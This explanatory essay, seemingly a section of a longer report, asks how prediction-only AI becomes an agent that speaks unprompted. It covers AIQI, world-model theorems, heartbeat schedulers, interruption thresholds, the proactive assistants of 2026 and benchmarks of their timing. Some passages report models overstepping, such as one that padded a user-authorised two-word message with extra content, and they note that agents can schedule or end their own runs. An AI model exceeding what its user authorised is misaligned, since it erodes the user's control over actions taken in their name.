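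Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that one of the assumptions nearly amounts to assuming the conclusion. He describes an agent that wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Reaching the island is worth 1, staying put is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent has never jumped in and gives itself only a 40% chance of choosing to swim, jumping has an expected value of 0.4, so it stays put and never learns that it would have swum. Wyeth offered a more transparent theorem of his own, but later marked it as broken.

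Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repaired the result by having the agent choose at random a small fraction of the time, so that it sometimes jumps. They also designed an agent, AIQI, that relies on prediction even more heavily:

```
repeat:
    for each possible action a:
        value[a] = predicted total reward if we do a now
    do the action with the highest value (or, occasionally, a random one)
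    record the action, the observation and the reward
```

AIQI predicts only how much reward it will collect over the next stretch of time, without simulating its environment or searching for a plan. An oracle in this loop would never have to answer a planning question, so people could build an agent with it even if it refused such questions. Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, AIQI's performance eventually comes as close as one likes to the best possible.

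The proof assumes that the correct predictor is among those AIQI considers. This assumption is delicate because AIQI's future reward depends on its later choices, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee point to a known mathematical solution, the reflective oracle. This idealised device can answer questions about programs that consult it, because it may answer at random when giving any definite answer would make that answer wrong.

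The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent with the best anyone could do *from the agent's current position*. Random choices will sometimes include sinking, and an agent that has drowned still meets the standard because no choice could now improve its outcome. Catt and colleagues mention an earlier proof that agents satisfying stricter standards of this kind are certain to die.

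Even in AIQI, prediction alone would only produce a number. To act, the program must also count some outcomes as rewards, pick the action with the highest predicted number, and carry it out.

Engineers do not always separate these steps. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that recent video generators and "world-action models" blur the boundaries between predicting the world, simulating it and generating actions. A model that outputs a robot's next movement together with the next camera image needs no separate rule for choosing the movement, but someone must still connect its output to the motors.

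### Capable agents must contain a world model

An oracle can have all the knowledge an agent needs without being an agent. But Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent able to achieve many different goals must have learned to predict its environment, even if its designers never gave it an explicit model.

Their agent receives a goal and the history so far, and outputs an action. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can always see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal can require up to n sub-goals in order. The agent may be far from perfect, but for every goal its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues show how to work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. If an action in some state leads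 to a certain next state with probability P, their estimate of P is wrong by at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose an agent can handle goals with up to 101 sub-goals and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. If the true probability P is 0.5, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. But the agent may still know little about rare events. If P is 0.001, the error can be about 0.006, or six times P. A system could therefore manage a reservoir well without having learned how likely the dam is to fail.

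The method is similar to extracting a plan with yes-or-no questions. An investigator gives the agent two mutually exclusive goals and sees which one it pursues. Suppose a valve sometimes sticks. The agent must use its first action to bet on whether the valve will stick at most 30 times in 100 tries or more often, and it succeeds if the bet is right. A competent agent picks the more likely option. The investigator then varies the threshold of 30 until the agent switches its bet, which shows roughly how often the valve sticks.

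Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action, because such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. The proof also shows only that the agent contains the information, not that it uses the information to plan. The original theorem covers only environments that the agent can see in full, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with an incomplete view.

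AIQI performs well without a model of its environment, but this does not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Their theorem applies to agents that succeed at many different goals, whereas AIQI has to predict only one kind of reward. The theorem also allows an agent's knowledge of its environment to be implicit in its behaviour.

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older methods. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a world model and observed behaviour. Their method derives a world model from behaviour and a goal. Each method needs two of the three to find the third. A world model alone, however accurate, determines neither a goal nor a way of behaving.

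### When a predictor treats its own choices as evidence

The loop works as described only if the predictor answers "what if" questions correctly, and a model trained to continue records of human behaviour may not. For example, one could record an expert at work, train a model to predict the expert's next action, and carry out whatever it predicts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can fail because the model treats its own actions as evidence about the world, an error the paper calls self-delusion.

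In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew beforehand.

If the model sees the expert open box 1, it should be certain that a prize will appear:

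P(prize | expert opens box 1) = 1

Now the model has to choose for itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. The correct probability is an average over the two possible arrangements:

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

But in every record where someone opened box 1, there was a prize inside. If the model treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it will predict a prize with certainty whether it picks box 1 or box 2.

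The error can make a model more confident in a guess after it sees evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues also consider a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model starts by giving arm 3 a 20% chance of being the best. It then pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, which should lower the probability to about 8%. But if the model treats the pull as the expert's, the probability rises to 33%, because the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best.

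In one simulation of this kind, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although arm 1 was the best and the 20 rounds produced only five wins. In another it settled mostly on arm 2, and in a third it happened to settle on arm 1. When the model learned only from the results of its choices, and didn't treat the choices themselves as evidence, it tried several arms and ended up mostly on arm 1 in all three runs.

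Asking for a successful outcome can cause the same error. In a reservoir's records, high releases go with high water, so a model asked to continue the record so that it ends with a full reservoir will probably suggest high releases, even in a dry year, when they would empty it.

Language models are vulnerable to self-delusion because their own words become part of the text they continue. If a restaurant's chatbot guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it may then treat the guess as though it came from someone who had read the menu. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text makes the hidden facts clear, and large when the text is ambiguous and the model can't gather more information.

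Training can prevent the error if an expert is available. The model chooses an action, then the expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what she would have done. The training program penalises the model for giving her action a low probability, and the exercise continues from the action the model took. Old records can't replace the expert, however many there are, because a record that begins with the model's action may come from a case where the hidden facts were different.

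An all-knowing oracle would not make this mistake if the question made clear who chose each action, so the reservoir program records "we chose" next to each valve setting. Ortega and colleagues likewise recommend representing an action with one symbol when the model observes it and an entirely different symbol when the model chooses it.

However, an agent should sometimes treat its own actions as evidence. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms corrupts its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions but doesn't predict them, so it would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that also learned from its past actions could discover that it misbehaves there and stay out. The robot's actions are good evidence of its reliability, even though a blind choice of box is no evidence of where the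 prize is.

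## What makes a system speak without being asked?

A language model computes nothing until a program calls it, so it can't detect on its own when to speak. The trigger for that call may be a clock, an event such as a new email, a continuous stream of sound or video, or an alarm that the system set during an earlier run.

### Clocks, events, streams and self-set alarms

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, uses a timer that its developers call a heartbeat. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page explains that the scaffold sends the model a standing instruction, every 30 minutes by default, to read and follow a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the model should reply with a fixed code word, which the scaffold discards. Any other reply can go to the user as an alert. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar timer for another agent, with intervals as short as 60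 seconds.

OpenClaw's model receives the standing instruction as a user message. A person whose phone buzzes at half past eight didn't ask for anything, but the model is answering a question it received a moment earlier. Adding a timer to a model that never speaks first produces a system that does. Even an oracle could therefore be the main part of a system with initiative.

Ordinary code also controls which replies are delivered. By default, OpenClaw runs the heartbeat but doesn't send the result to any outside channel until someone chooses one. It also discards any reply that begins or ends with the code word and has at most 300 other characters. If a model correctly warned "The dam will fail at six" and then added the code word by mistake, nobody would receive the warning.

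Checking costs money even when the model has nothing to report. OpenClaw's estimate is that a run with the full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens, or 4.8 million a day at the default interval. Starting with a clean history cuts each run to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens.

Scheduled checks also cause delay. If a system checks every 30 minutes, news that breaks at a random moment waits 15 minutes on average. An event trigger avoids this delay. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), since September 2026 users can have ChatGPT start work when something changes in a connected app, such as when a message arrives in a chosen channel. But somebody has to specify the event in advance, so a dam's operators can set a trigger for a high water reading but not for a kind of fault that nobody has thought of.

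Other assistants take in sound or video continuously. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) describes assistants that listen to a medical consultation, or to teachers planning lessons, and step in only when they can help. The speech agent in *Jarvis* (2026) follows a group discussion in the same way. Software still has to divide the stream into moments at which the assistant could speak, and the assistant should stay silent at most of them. If there were one such moment every second, or 86,400 a day, an assistant that wrongly spoke at one in a thousand would interrupt its user about 86 times a day.

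A system can also arrange its own next run. OpenClaw's checklist is an ordinary file, and users can tell the agent to update it, for example by adding a task to look at the calendar every two hours. The agent could end its heartbeats by emptying the file, because the scaffold skips the run when the checklist is blank. If each run can schedule another, one message from a person may keep a system going indefinitely. But someone still had to send that message, and the scaffold had to contain code that turns a line in a file into a call to the model.

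A system can speak first without deciding to. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a timer, which makes no proactive decision because the user has already set when it will go off. The paper defines a proactive system as one that chooses something its instructions left open, such as the moment or the task, based on what it believes about the user and the situation. The system must also be able to stay silent. A smoke alarm has initiative but doesn't meet this definition, because its circuit always sounds the alarm once the smoke is thick enough.

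### Don't people need triggers too?

People constantly receive input such as light, noise and hunger, and they usually remark on the weather after looking out of the window. So perhaps a chatbot is silent between messages only because engineers feed it text in separate pieces, and a camera and a microphone would remove this difference between it and people.

Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an AI Act?*, give this objection some support. In their model of human behaviour, motivation doesn't always lead to action by itself, but needs a trigger. They offer the model as an aid to designers and have not tested it, but the point is plausible. Someone who means to phone a friend may do so only after seeing her photograph.

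People need triggers too, as the objection says, and engineers can give a machine as many as they like. But in Jung and colleagues' model, a trigger works by activating a motivation that is already there. A parent may sleep through loud traffic and wake to a baby's quieter cry. An oracle attached to a microphone would receive an endless recording with no question in it. It could transcribe the sound, predict the next second of it or output nothing, and knowing everything about the sound wouldn't determine which it did. Engineers would have to make some sounds matter more to it than others, through an explicit rule or training.

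### When is it worth speaking?

The rule engineers use most often is older than language models. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) traces it to research on mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the computer can take the next step. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that examined each email its user opened. LookOut used the words in the email to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If the probability was high enough, it opened the user's calendar and filled in the appointment.

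Horvitz considers four outcomes, because the user either wants help or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't. He gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. With p for the probability that she wants help, the expected utilities are:

```
speak:        p × u(speak, wanted)  + (1 − p) × u(speak, unwanted)
stay silent:  p × u(silent, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(silent, unwanted)
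```

Two differences between these utilities are enough to decide:

- B, the benefit, is u(speak, wanted) − u(silent, wanted).
- C, the cost, is u(silent, unwanted) − u(speak, unwanted).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives pB − (1 − p)C. Speaking is better when this is above zero, which means when

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a reminder about a gate inspection has a value of 10 to the reservoir manager if she wants it. While she is sorting her email, an unwanted reminder has a value of −1, so the system should speak if the probability that she wants the reminder is above 1/11, or about 0.09. While she is on the phone to the emergency services, an unwanted reminder has a value of −15, and the threshold rises to 15/25, or 0.6. If the system estimates a 30% chance that she wants the reminder, it should speak in the first case, where the expected value of speaking is 2.3, and stay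 silent in the second, where it is −7.5.

The estimate of what she wants is the same in both cases, and only her situation differs. In similar examples from Horvitz, deep concentration on another task raises C, while a larger screen lowers it because an unwanted calendar covers less of what the user is looking at. Being in a hurry can raise B, since going without help is then worse.

LookOut could also ask the user whether she wants help. Asking usually does less harm than acting wrongly, but it is slightly worse than doing the right thing unprompted, because she has to answer. Suppose that acting has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 15, as before, while asking has a benefit of 8 and a harm of 1. The system should then stay silent if p is below 0.11, ask if p is between 0.11 and 0.875, and act without asking if p is higher. In some tests, the agent in *Jarvis* can similarly raise a virtual hand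 and wait for someone to let it speak.

A system doesn't have to calculate any of this explicitly. LookOut's users could set the two thresholds themselves, and Horvitz notes that any threshold implies a view of the harms and benefits. For example, someone who lets an assistant speak only when it is more than 90% sure its help is wanted is treating the harm of an unwanted interruption as nine times the benefit of wanted help. OpenClaw's instruction to report whatever "needs attention" contains no numbers, so the model has to work out how bad an unnecessary message would be.

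### Waiting and permission

The simple threshold ignores the fact that a system can stay silent now and still speak later. Tang and colleagues therefore compare the value of speaking now with the value of waiting and then doing whatever is best.

Suppose p is 0.5, B is 10 and C is 5. The threshold is 0.33, so under the simple rule the system should speak, for an expected gain of 2.5. But suppose the system will know in ten minutes whether the manager wants help, and the delay would reduce the benefit only from 10 to 9. If it waits, it will speak only if she wants help, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 9, or 4.5. It should therefore wait, even though p is well above the threshold. If the delay would reduce the benefit to 4, the expected gain from waiting is only 2, and the system should speak at once.

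Tang and colleagues remove forbidden actions before the system compares the remaining ones. If a lack of permission were just another drawback, a large enough benefit could outweigh it, and a system that was confident in its own judgement could justify almost any action. The system keeps a record of what the user has authorised, and only her verified consent can extend it. So a system that is 99% sure the manager would want a gate opened may ask her, but may not open it without her consent. Tang and colleagues also exclude any action whose chance of causing severe harm is above a fixed limit.

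An's *When Should the Agent Speak?* surveys assistants for smart glasses and similar devices, and organises the research around the same comparison of benefit and interruption. It identifies two groups of researchers who have hardly cited each other. Between 1999 and 2017, one group rigorously worked out the downsides of interrupting people, but had no assistant capable enough to make much use of the result. Since 2024, another group has had capable assistants but has rediscovered those downsides only in part. Some of its studies penalise false alarms, while others consider mental load, social rudeness or computing time.

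It is also hard to measure whether an assistant was right to speak. Designers of health apps can send prompts at random times and compare what happens next. For a walking app, they could count the user's steps over the following half hour. An argues that general assistants have no comparable validated outcome, so reinforcement learning has no reliable score to optimise. Counting how often users accept suggestions is a poor substitute. As Tang and colleagues explain, the system gets feedback when a user rejects its help, but not on whether she needed help when it stayed silent. Training on acceptance would favour moments when people readily say yes and could overlook people who would have benefited from help.

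### What an all-knowing system would still need

An all-knowing oracle could skip most of this arithmetic. It would know whether the manager wants help, so p would be 1 or 0, except where the evidence doesn't settle what she wants. Under the rule, it should speak when p is 1 if B is positive, and stay silent when p is 0 if interrupting her would do any harm. The oracle would have no reason to ask what she wants or wait for more evidence, though it might still need her permission or have to wait until she puts down the phone.

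Perfect knowledge isn't enough to determine B and C. Suppose the oracle knows that a patient will develop an incurable disease, that she would rather not hear about it, and that her brother thinks she should. It can describe exactly what each of them wants and how each would feel afterwards. But to get a single number for the benefit of telling her, somebody still has to decide how much each person's wishes count.

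The rule also lets through too many facts. Suppose the manager would be glad to hear a thousand facts today but has time for only twenty. For each of them p is 1 and B is positive, so they all pass. Choosing the best twenty requires a common scale for comparing, say, a cheaper supplier of valves with news of an old friend. An oracle can apply such a scale once someone has chosen it. It could even predict which scale the manager would choose after long reflection, but someone would still have to choose her reflective judgement as the standard.

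Developers currently make many of these choices. *LLAMAPIE* (2025) describes an assistant that listens through an earpiece and whispers help to its wearer during conversations. To create example dialogues, its developers gave a language model nine principles for how the assistant should behave. It should whisper only occasionally, in phrases of one to three words, and should never repeat information more than twice if the wearer ignores it. In writing rules like these, developers judge how much harm an interruption does, though nobody has written down a value for C.

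Something must also apply the rule. For an all-knowing oracle, a very short program would do:

```
every minute:
    reply = oracle("By the manager's own values, what should she hear now? " +
                   "If nothing, answer 'nothing'.")
    if reply != "nothing":
        send_to_manager(reply)
```

With this program running, the manager would hear about the failing dam without asking. The program is OpenClaw's heartbeat running on a perfect model. The oracle could have written the whole program on request, but its knowledge alone would not have started it.

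### The proactive assistants of 2026

Companies began selling this arrangement to the public on a large scale in 2026. OpenAI had tried a version a year earlier with Pulse, a ChatGPT feature meant to help people even when they don't think to ask. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) mentioned Clippy, the animated paper clip in Microsoft Office that users found annoying, and warned that not everyone would want a chatbot that spoke first.

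Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, credits the start-up Instinct with helping to set off the latest wave of proactive assistants. Its assistant messages users from the start to tell them what it can do. Siegler thinks this matters because people who can ask for anything often can't think of anything to ask, or try one idea and then stop. Users of an all-knowing oracle would have the same problem on a larger scale, since they might never think of the questions whose answers would help them most.

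Meta's assistant, Muse, offers ideas in a feed and nudges users directly. According to Siegler, the new assistants monitor a user's inbox, calendar and to-do list to work out what to remind her about, and sometimes suggest actions they could take for her. He expects people to switch them off if they speak too often or seem to know too much, though he found that Muse and OpenAI's assistant struck a good balance in early use.

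Anthropic (2026) opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October, describing it as an app in which Claude works as a proactive agent. Engadget's *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026) reported that a week later people still had to join a waiting list, which was open only in the United States.

OpenAI introduced assistants called dots on 29 September. It describes them as always-on, and each has its own computer in the cloud. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, said that a dot with no assigned work regularly reviews the information it has about the user, their past conversations and the sources it can reach. It then researches how it could be more useful and makes a proposal (Chaco Prensa, *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots*, 2026). A timer therefore starts this research. Users can also give a dot scheduled tasks, and ChatGPT can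 respond to events in Gmail, Slack or GitHub.

The information a dot can read depends on what its user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists email and calendars from Google, Microsoft and Apple's iCloud, files in Google Drive, and health and financial information the user chooses to share. With these, a dot might point out that a subscription has become more expensive, or suggest a better time for a training run after the user's schedule changes.

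A dot's permissions are narrower when nobody has given it a task. During this unprompted research it can read connected sources and save private notes, but its research tools can't message other people, change anything through a plugin, or control a browser or computer. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, which quotes these limits from OpenAI's help pages, adds that neither the user's settings nor the dot can override them. Tang and colleagues recommend hard limits of this kind. A dot can still contact its own user, and since late October some American subscribers have received unprompted updates by text message.

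For other work, users can write rules that sort actions into those a dot may take alone, those that need approval and those it may never take, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The dot noticed this by itself, prepared an invoice and sent it after the tester approved. The user also reviews and approves each purchase, and a dot needs approval to log in to a website with a saved password.

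OpenAI's first settings were very cautious, and Embiricos said users had complained about constant requests for permission. OpenAI has since said that dots are less likely to ask again for permission a user has already given, but still check before taking important actions.

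## How well do current models judge when to speak?

If a program lets current models decide when to speak, they mostly speak too early or too often. In ordinary conversations, where nobody tells them to look for chances to help, they tend to answer the question and add little else. Several experiments from 2026 measured these tendencies, and some also compared them with how much the models know.

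### Speaking too early and too often

*From Reactive to Proactive* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested voice assistants with ProVoice-Bench, a set of 1,182 samples that combine synthetic speech with records from an imaginary user's phone. In some samples, the assistant should offer help because the user has hinted at a need, or correct her because her phone's records contradict what she said. In others, it should wait for a topic or sound she has told it to listen for. Many samples contain no such cue, so the assistant should stay silent.

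Xu and colleagues tested seven configurations of open audio models. One model, Step-Audio-R1, spoke in 87% of the samples that called for silence. When it reasoned step by step first, this fell to 29%, and its overall accuracy was 79%, the highest of the seven configurations. But when the cue was a sound such as an alarm, reasoning increased needless interruptions in all three models tested with and without it.

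Even the configuration that interrupted least, Qwen3-Omni with reasoning, spoke in 17% of the samples where it should have stayed silent and 74% of those where it should have spoken. If an hour of daily life contained 100 moments when it could speak, and it should speak at only 5 of them, then at those rates it would speak at about 4 of the 5 and interrupt needlessly about 16 times.

*HALO* (Pei, Wang et al., 2026) tested newer models using 50 imaginary people, each with email, a calendar, a wallet and files, and 400 scenarios in which a need gradually becomes apparent, such as a person lacking supplies for an upcoming trip. The model sees the events so far, can search the person's records, and then takes one action or none. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models.

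The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 73% of the time, and the worst, GPT-OSS-20B, did so 30% of the time. In 61% of the rejected responses, the help came too early or went too far. The two best models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, took no action about 30% of the time, while seven of the other eight took no action at most 5% of the time.

Restraint made a large difference between two of Google's models. At the same 623 moments in the scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro stepped in 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gained 6 points from additional acceptable help but lost 21 points by acting when silence would have been acceptable. When Gemini 3.8 Flash rightly stayed silent, it still ran about 17 commands on average, compared with 15 when it rightly stepped in.

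*When Should AI Chime In?* tested timing alone by giving models a message and asking when to send it. Groups of two to four people chatted online about a research topic or a plan such as a weekend trip. Afterwards, they wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, and marked the best point to send each one and the range of points they would have accepted.

Fifteen models, in 28 configurations, then placed the same messages. In the live version, they saw the chat one turn at a time and could not take back a sent message. In the hindsight version, they saw the whole chat and picked where each message should go. People who had not taken part in the chats also did the live version.

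| Who placed the message | Matched a participant's ideal point | Within a participant's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Outsiders, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Models, with hindsight | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

In the live version, 46% of the models' messages came before any participant would have accepted them, and only 1% came too late. The outsiders were too early 40% of the time, so the task is hard for people too. Their lead over the average model is small and is based on at most a few hundred placements. The best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, matched an ideal point 33% of the time, more often than the outsiders did.

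In the live version, a small chance of speaking too early at each turn adds up over a chat. Suppose a message belongs halfway through a 50-turn chat, and at each of the 25 earlier turns there is a 3% chance that the model sends it by mistake. The chance that it sends the message too early is then 1 − 0.97²⁵, or 53%. A model could reduce these errors by comparing the value of speaking now with the value of waiting, as Tang and colleagues recommend, but the models' written reasoning for sending a message considered waiting for a better moment in only 0.14% of cases. In 93% of cases, it covered only the message's relevance.

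### Saying too little

Models can also say too little. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has finished preparing an event and mentions that she will load her car after work the next day. One model wishes her a safe drive, while another suggests packing in reverse order so that the things she needs first come out first.

Harfi and colleagues tested 16 models in 198 dialogues with a simulated user. One language model planned which details the user would reveal and wrote the marking criteria before each reply, and another turned the plan into natural messages. The model under test saw only the conversation. At 624 points in the dialogues, a language model judged whether the tested model's reply addressed something the user had implied but not said.

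The models did fairly well while a task was under way. The best scores were 73% for inferring a need from one detail (Qwen3.5-397B) and 75% for combining several details (GPT-5.5). But once the user had signalled that the task was finished, even GPT-5.5 offered a useful next step only 37% of the time, and 14 of the 16 models did so less than 20% of the time. In a sample of these failures, 44% of the replies ended with empty pleasantries and 45% repeated what the model had already delivered.

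These scores measure what a model adds to a reply, which is narrower than initiative, because the user's message still triggers every reply.

*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou et al., 2026) tested whether assistants ask questions whose answers will be useful only later. For example, if a user never mentions that she dislikes crowded events, an assistant that doesn't ask may later accept an invitation to one on her behalf. Eight leading models worked through everyday tasks for 20 simulated users, who had 284 such preferences between them. Each model then handled further tasks while the user was away, and success on each task depended on one of these preferences.

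Without special instructions, the models succeeded at 15% to 24% of the later tasks. When Wu and colleagues told them the relevant preference, they succeeded at 83% to 97%, so the hard part was finding out the preference. When told that they could ask about lasting preferences, six of the eight models still asked at most about one such question every seven sessions. When told to ask one question per session, seven of the eight did, but only 6% to 10% of their questions uncovered a relevant preference. Neither instruction closed more than 15.5% of the gap between the success rate without instructions and the rate when told the preference, for any model.

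Wu and colleagues did not test people on the same task, and a thoughtful human assistant might also struggle to guess which of a stranger's many preferences will matter. The scoring gives no credit for a sensible question about something that isn't on the list.

The difference in setting probably explains much of why the models erred in opposite directions. In the group chats, each model's instructions said that it held information that could help, and a program prompted it at every turn to decide whether to speak. Harfi and colleagues gave their models no hint that they wanted unrequested suggestions. Models that look for a chance to help seem to find one too easily, while models in an ordinary chat mostly just answer, as they were trained to do.

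### Does knowing more make a model better at this?

Harfi and colleagues calculated how closely their results correlated with models' scores on six standard tests, which cover general and scientific knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise together perfectly, and 0 means that there is no such pattern. Scores for inferring a need from one detail had an average correlation of 0.80 with the standard tests, and scores for combining several details averaged 0.86. Both are close to the average among the standard tests themselves, 0.83. Scores for offering a useful next step after a finished task had an average correlation of only 0.51 with the standard tests.

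Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between models on one score that another score can account for. That share is roughly two-thirds to three-quarters for the first two skills and one-quarter for the third. For example, Kimi-K2.6 beat GPT-5.5 on one programming test and came within two points of it on another, but it offered a useful next step only 7% of the time.

The figure of 0.51 is uncertain because it comes from only 16 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.71. Most of the models also scored so low on next steps that their scores varied little, which may have weakened the correlation with other tests.

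Harfi and colleagues conclude that the models are reticent out of habit and are capable of better. When they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the marking criteria, human raters preferred its new replies to its usual ones in 80% of the 144 comparisons where they had a preference. This is good evidence that the model can write better replies. But the criteria were specific to each conversation and may have hinted at what to say, so the model might not have written those replies without them.

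*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) similarly found that agents that were good at doing useful work were not always good at fitting it around the user. The study tested 23 combinations of models and scaffolds in simulated scenarios lasting 7 to 10 days each. An agent's skill at finding and doing useful work correlated at only 0.31 with how well it scheduled that work, and at 0.34 with whether it went as far as the user wanted and no further.

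A model can overstep even when it has the relevant fact. In one scenario by Pei and colleagues, an imaginary user authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B both retrieved this restriction. Qwen3.8-27B sent the two words, while Claude Opus 5.5, which did better overall, added a name, a location and a request.

The group-chat experiment shows that knowledge helps with timing. With hindsight, the average model's choice was acceptable to 77% of a group's members, and a participant's choice was acceptable to about the same share of the other members. Much of the models' trouble in the live version therefore came from not knowing how the conversation would continue. An all-knowing oracle could often predict that, and it would already know the preferences that Wu and colleagues' assistants failed to ask about.

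In the hindsight version, however, the model is asked directly when a given message should appear, and an oracle would answer such questions extremely well. Harfi and colleagues' results concern what a model offers without being asked, which a high score on questions predicts much less reliably.

### Giving the decision to a separate controller

If timing depends only partly on knowledge, engineers may be able to handle it in a separate component. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, built a small controller that monitors a record of computer activity, such as file edits and website visits. It represents the record as a network that links each event to the files, programs and pages involved. After each event, it calculates the probability that help is worth offering and selects the items most likely to matter. If the probability is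 at least 0.5, a language model uses the recent activity and these items to write a suggestion.

The controller has 1.16 million trainable parameters and a fixed text encoder with 109 million more, so it is tiny compared with modern language models. It takes 11 milliseconds per event. Liu and colleagues compared trigger systems by how often each one scored a moment that required help higher than one that didn't. Guessing would achieve 50%. The controller achieved 74%, and the best of three triggers based on language models achieved 67%. Those three models were also small, so the comparison doesn't show that the controller would beat the strongest models at this task.

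Liu and colleagues connected the same controller to 14 language models without retraining them. Every model's F1 score, which is high only if a system catches most chances to help and raises few false alarms, went up, by an average of 16.7 points. Qwen3-8B gained 46 points, mainly because the share of its suggestions that were worth making rose from 15% to 57%. GPT-5.4 gained only 3 points.

The controller helped more by directing the language model's attention to relevant items than by deciding when to call the model. When Liu and colleagues made the model respond to every event but kept the rest of the system, the average score fell by 3.2 points. When they kept the timing but replaced the list of relevant items with random ones, it fell by 8.6 points.

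*Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) tests a similar division on video, pairing a timing model with a separate model that provides the help. Training only the timing model raised the F1 score by 12 points when the instructions specified what help to give, and by 5 points when they described only a general role.

In *Jarvis*, the speech agent that follows group discussions, ordinary code makes the final decision about whether to speak. A small open model compares the discussion with a shared document, flags any fact that the group has missed or got wrong, and checks whether someone has since supplied the right one. The code lets Jarvis speak only if the model has flagged the same problem on two turns and nobody has fixed it.

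In 180 sets of simulated discussions, Jarvis raised 91% of unanswered questions and 77% of uncorrected errors. It stayed silent 97% of the time after speakers corrected their own mistakes. Without the waiting rule and the check for corrections, the same model with the same document stayed silent only 16% of the time. Waiting also caused Jarvis to miss some errors that the model flagged only once.

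These systems show that a component that knows far less than the main model can decide when to call it, so initiative can be separated from knowledge in that sense. Good initiative is harder to separate, because the controller must understand the situation well enough to recognise when help would be worthwhile. Liu and colleagues' controller learned this from labelled examples and still ranked about a quarter of the pairs wrongly.

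### What counts as a good interruption?

Researchers have no agreed measure of a good interruption, partly because people want different things. Participants in the group chats all chose the same ideal point for only 30% of the messages. In live Zoom meetings with Jarvis, 14 of 23 people thought it spoke about the right amount, five thought it spoke too much, and four thought it spoke too little.

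The same 23 people compared Jarvis speaking directly at a pause with Jarvis raising its virtual hand first. Ten preferred the raised hand, five preferred direct speech and eight said it depended. On a five-point scale where higher meant less intrusive, direct speech averaged 3.57 and the raised hand averaged 4.70. However, everyone tried direct speech first, so some of the difference may come from getting used to Jarvis. Raising a hand also delayed Jarvis's contributions. The typical wait for permission was 6.5 seconds, but one in ten lasted more than 50 seconds, and nine contributions expired because nobody responded within a minute.

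Jarvis had an easier task than most assistants because its contributions could be checked against a document. Of the 164 contributions it prepared in the live meetings, 148 fully matched the document and only one was wrong. An assistant deciding whether to remind someone about an old friend has no document that shows whether the reminder would be welcome.

Many of the other experiments rely on language models as judges, which can distort the results. Harfi and colleagues used GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company as their top-scoring model, GPT-5.5. On a smaller set of dialogues, GPT-5.5 came first at offering next steps with all three judges tried, but its lead fell from 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 to 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi-K2.6.

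GPT-5.5 and many of the other models in these tests have since been replaced, so the exact scores are out of date. But the tendency to act too early has lasted longer. It appears in both the voice models that Xu and colleagues tested in the spring and the newer models that Pei and colleagues tested in October.

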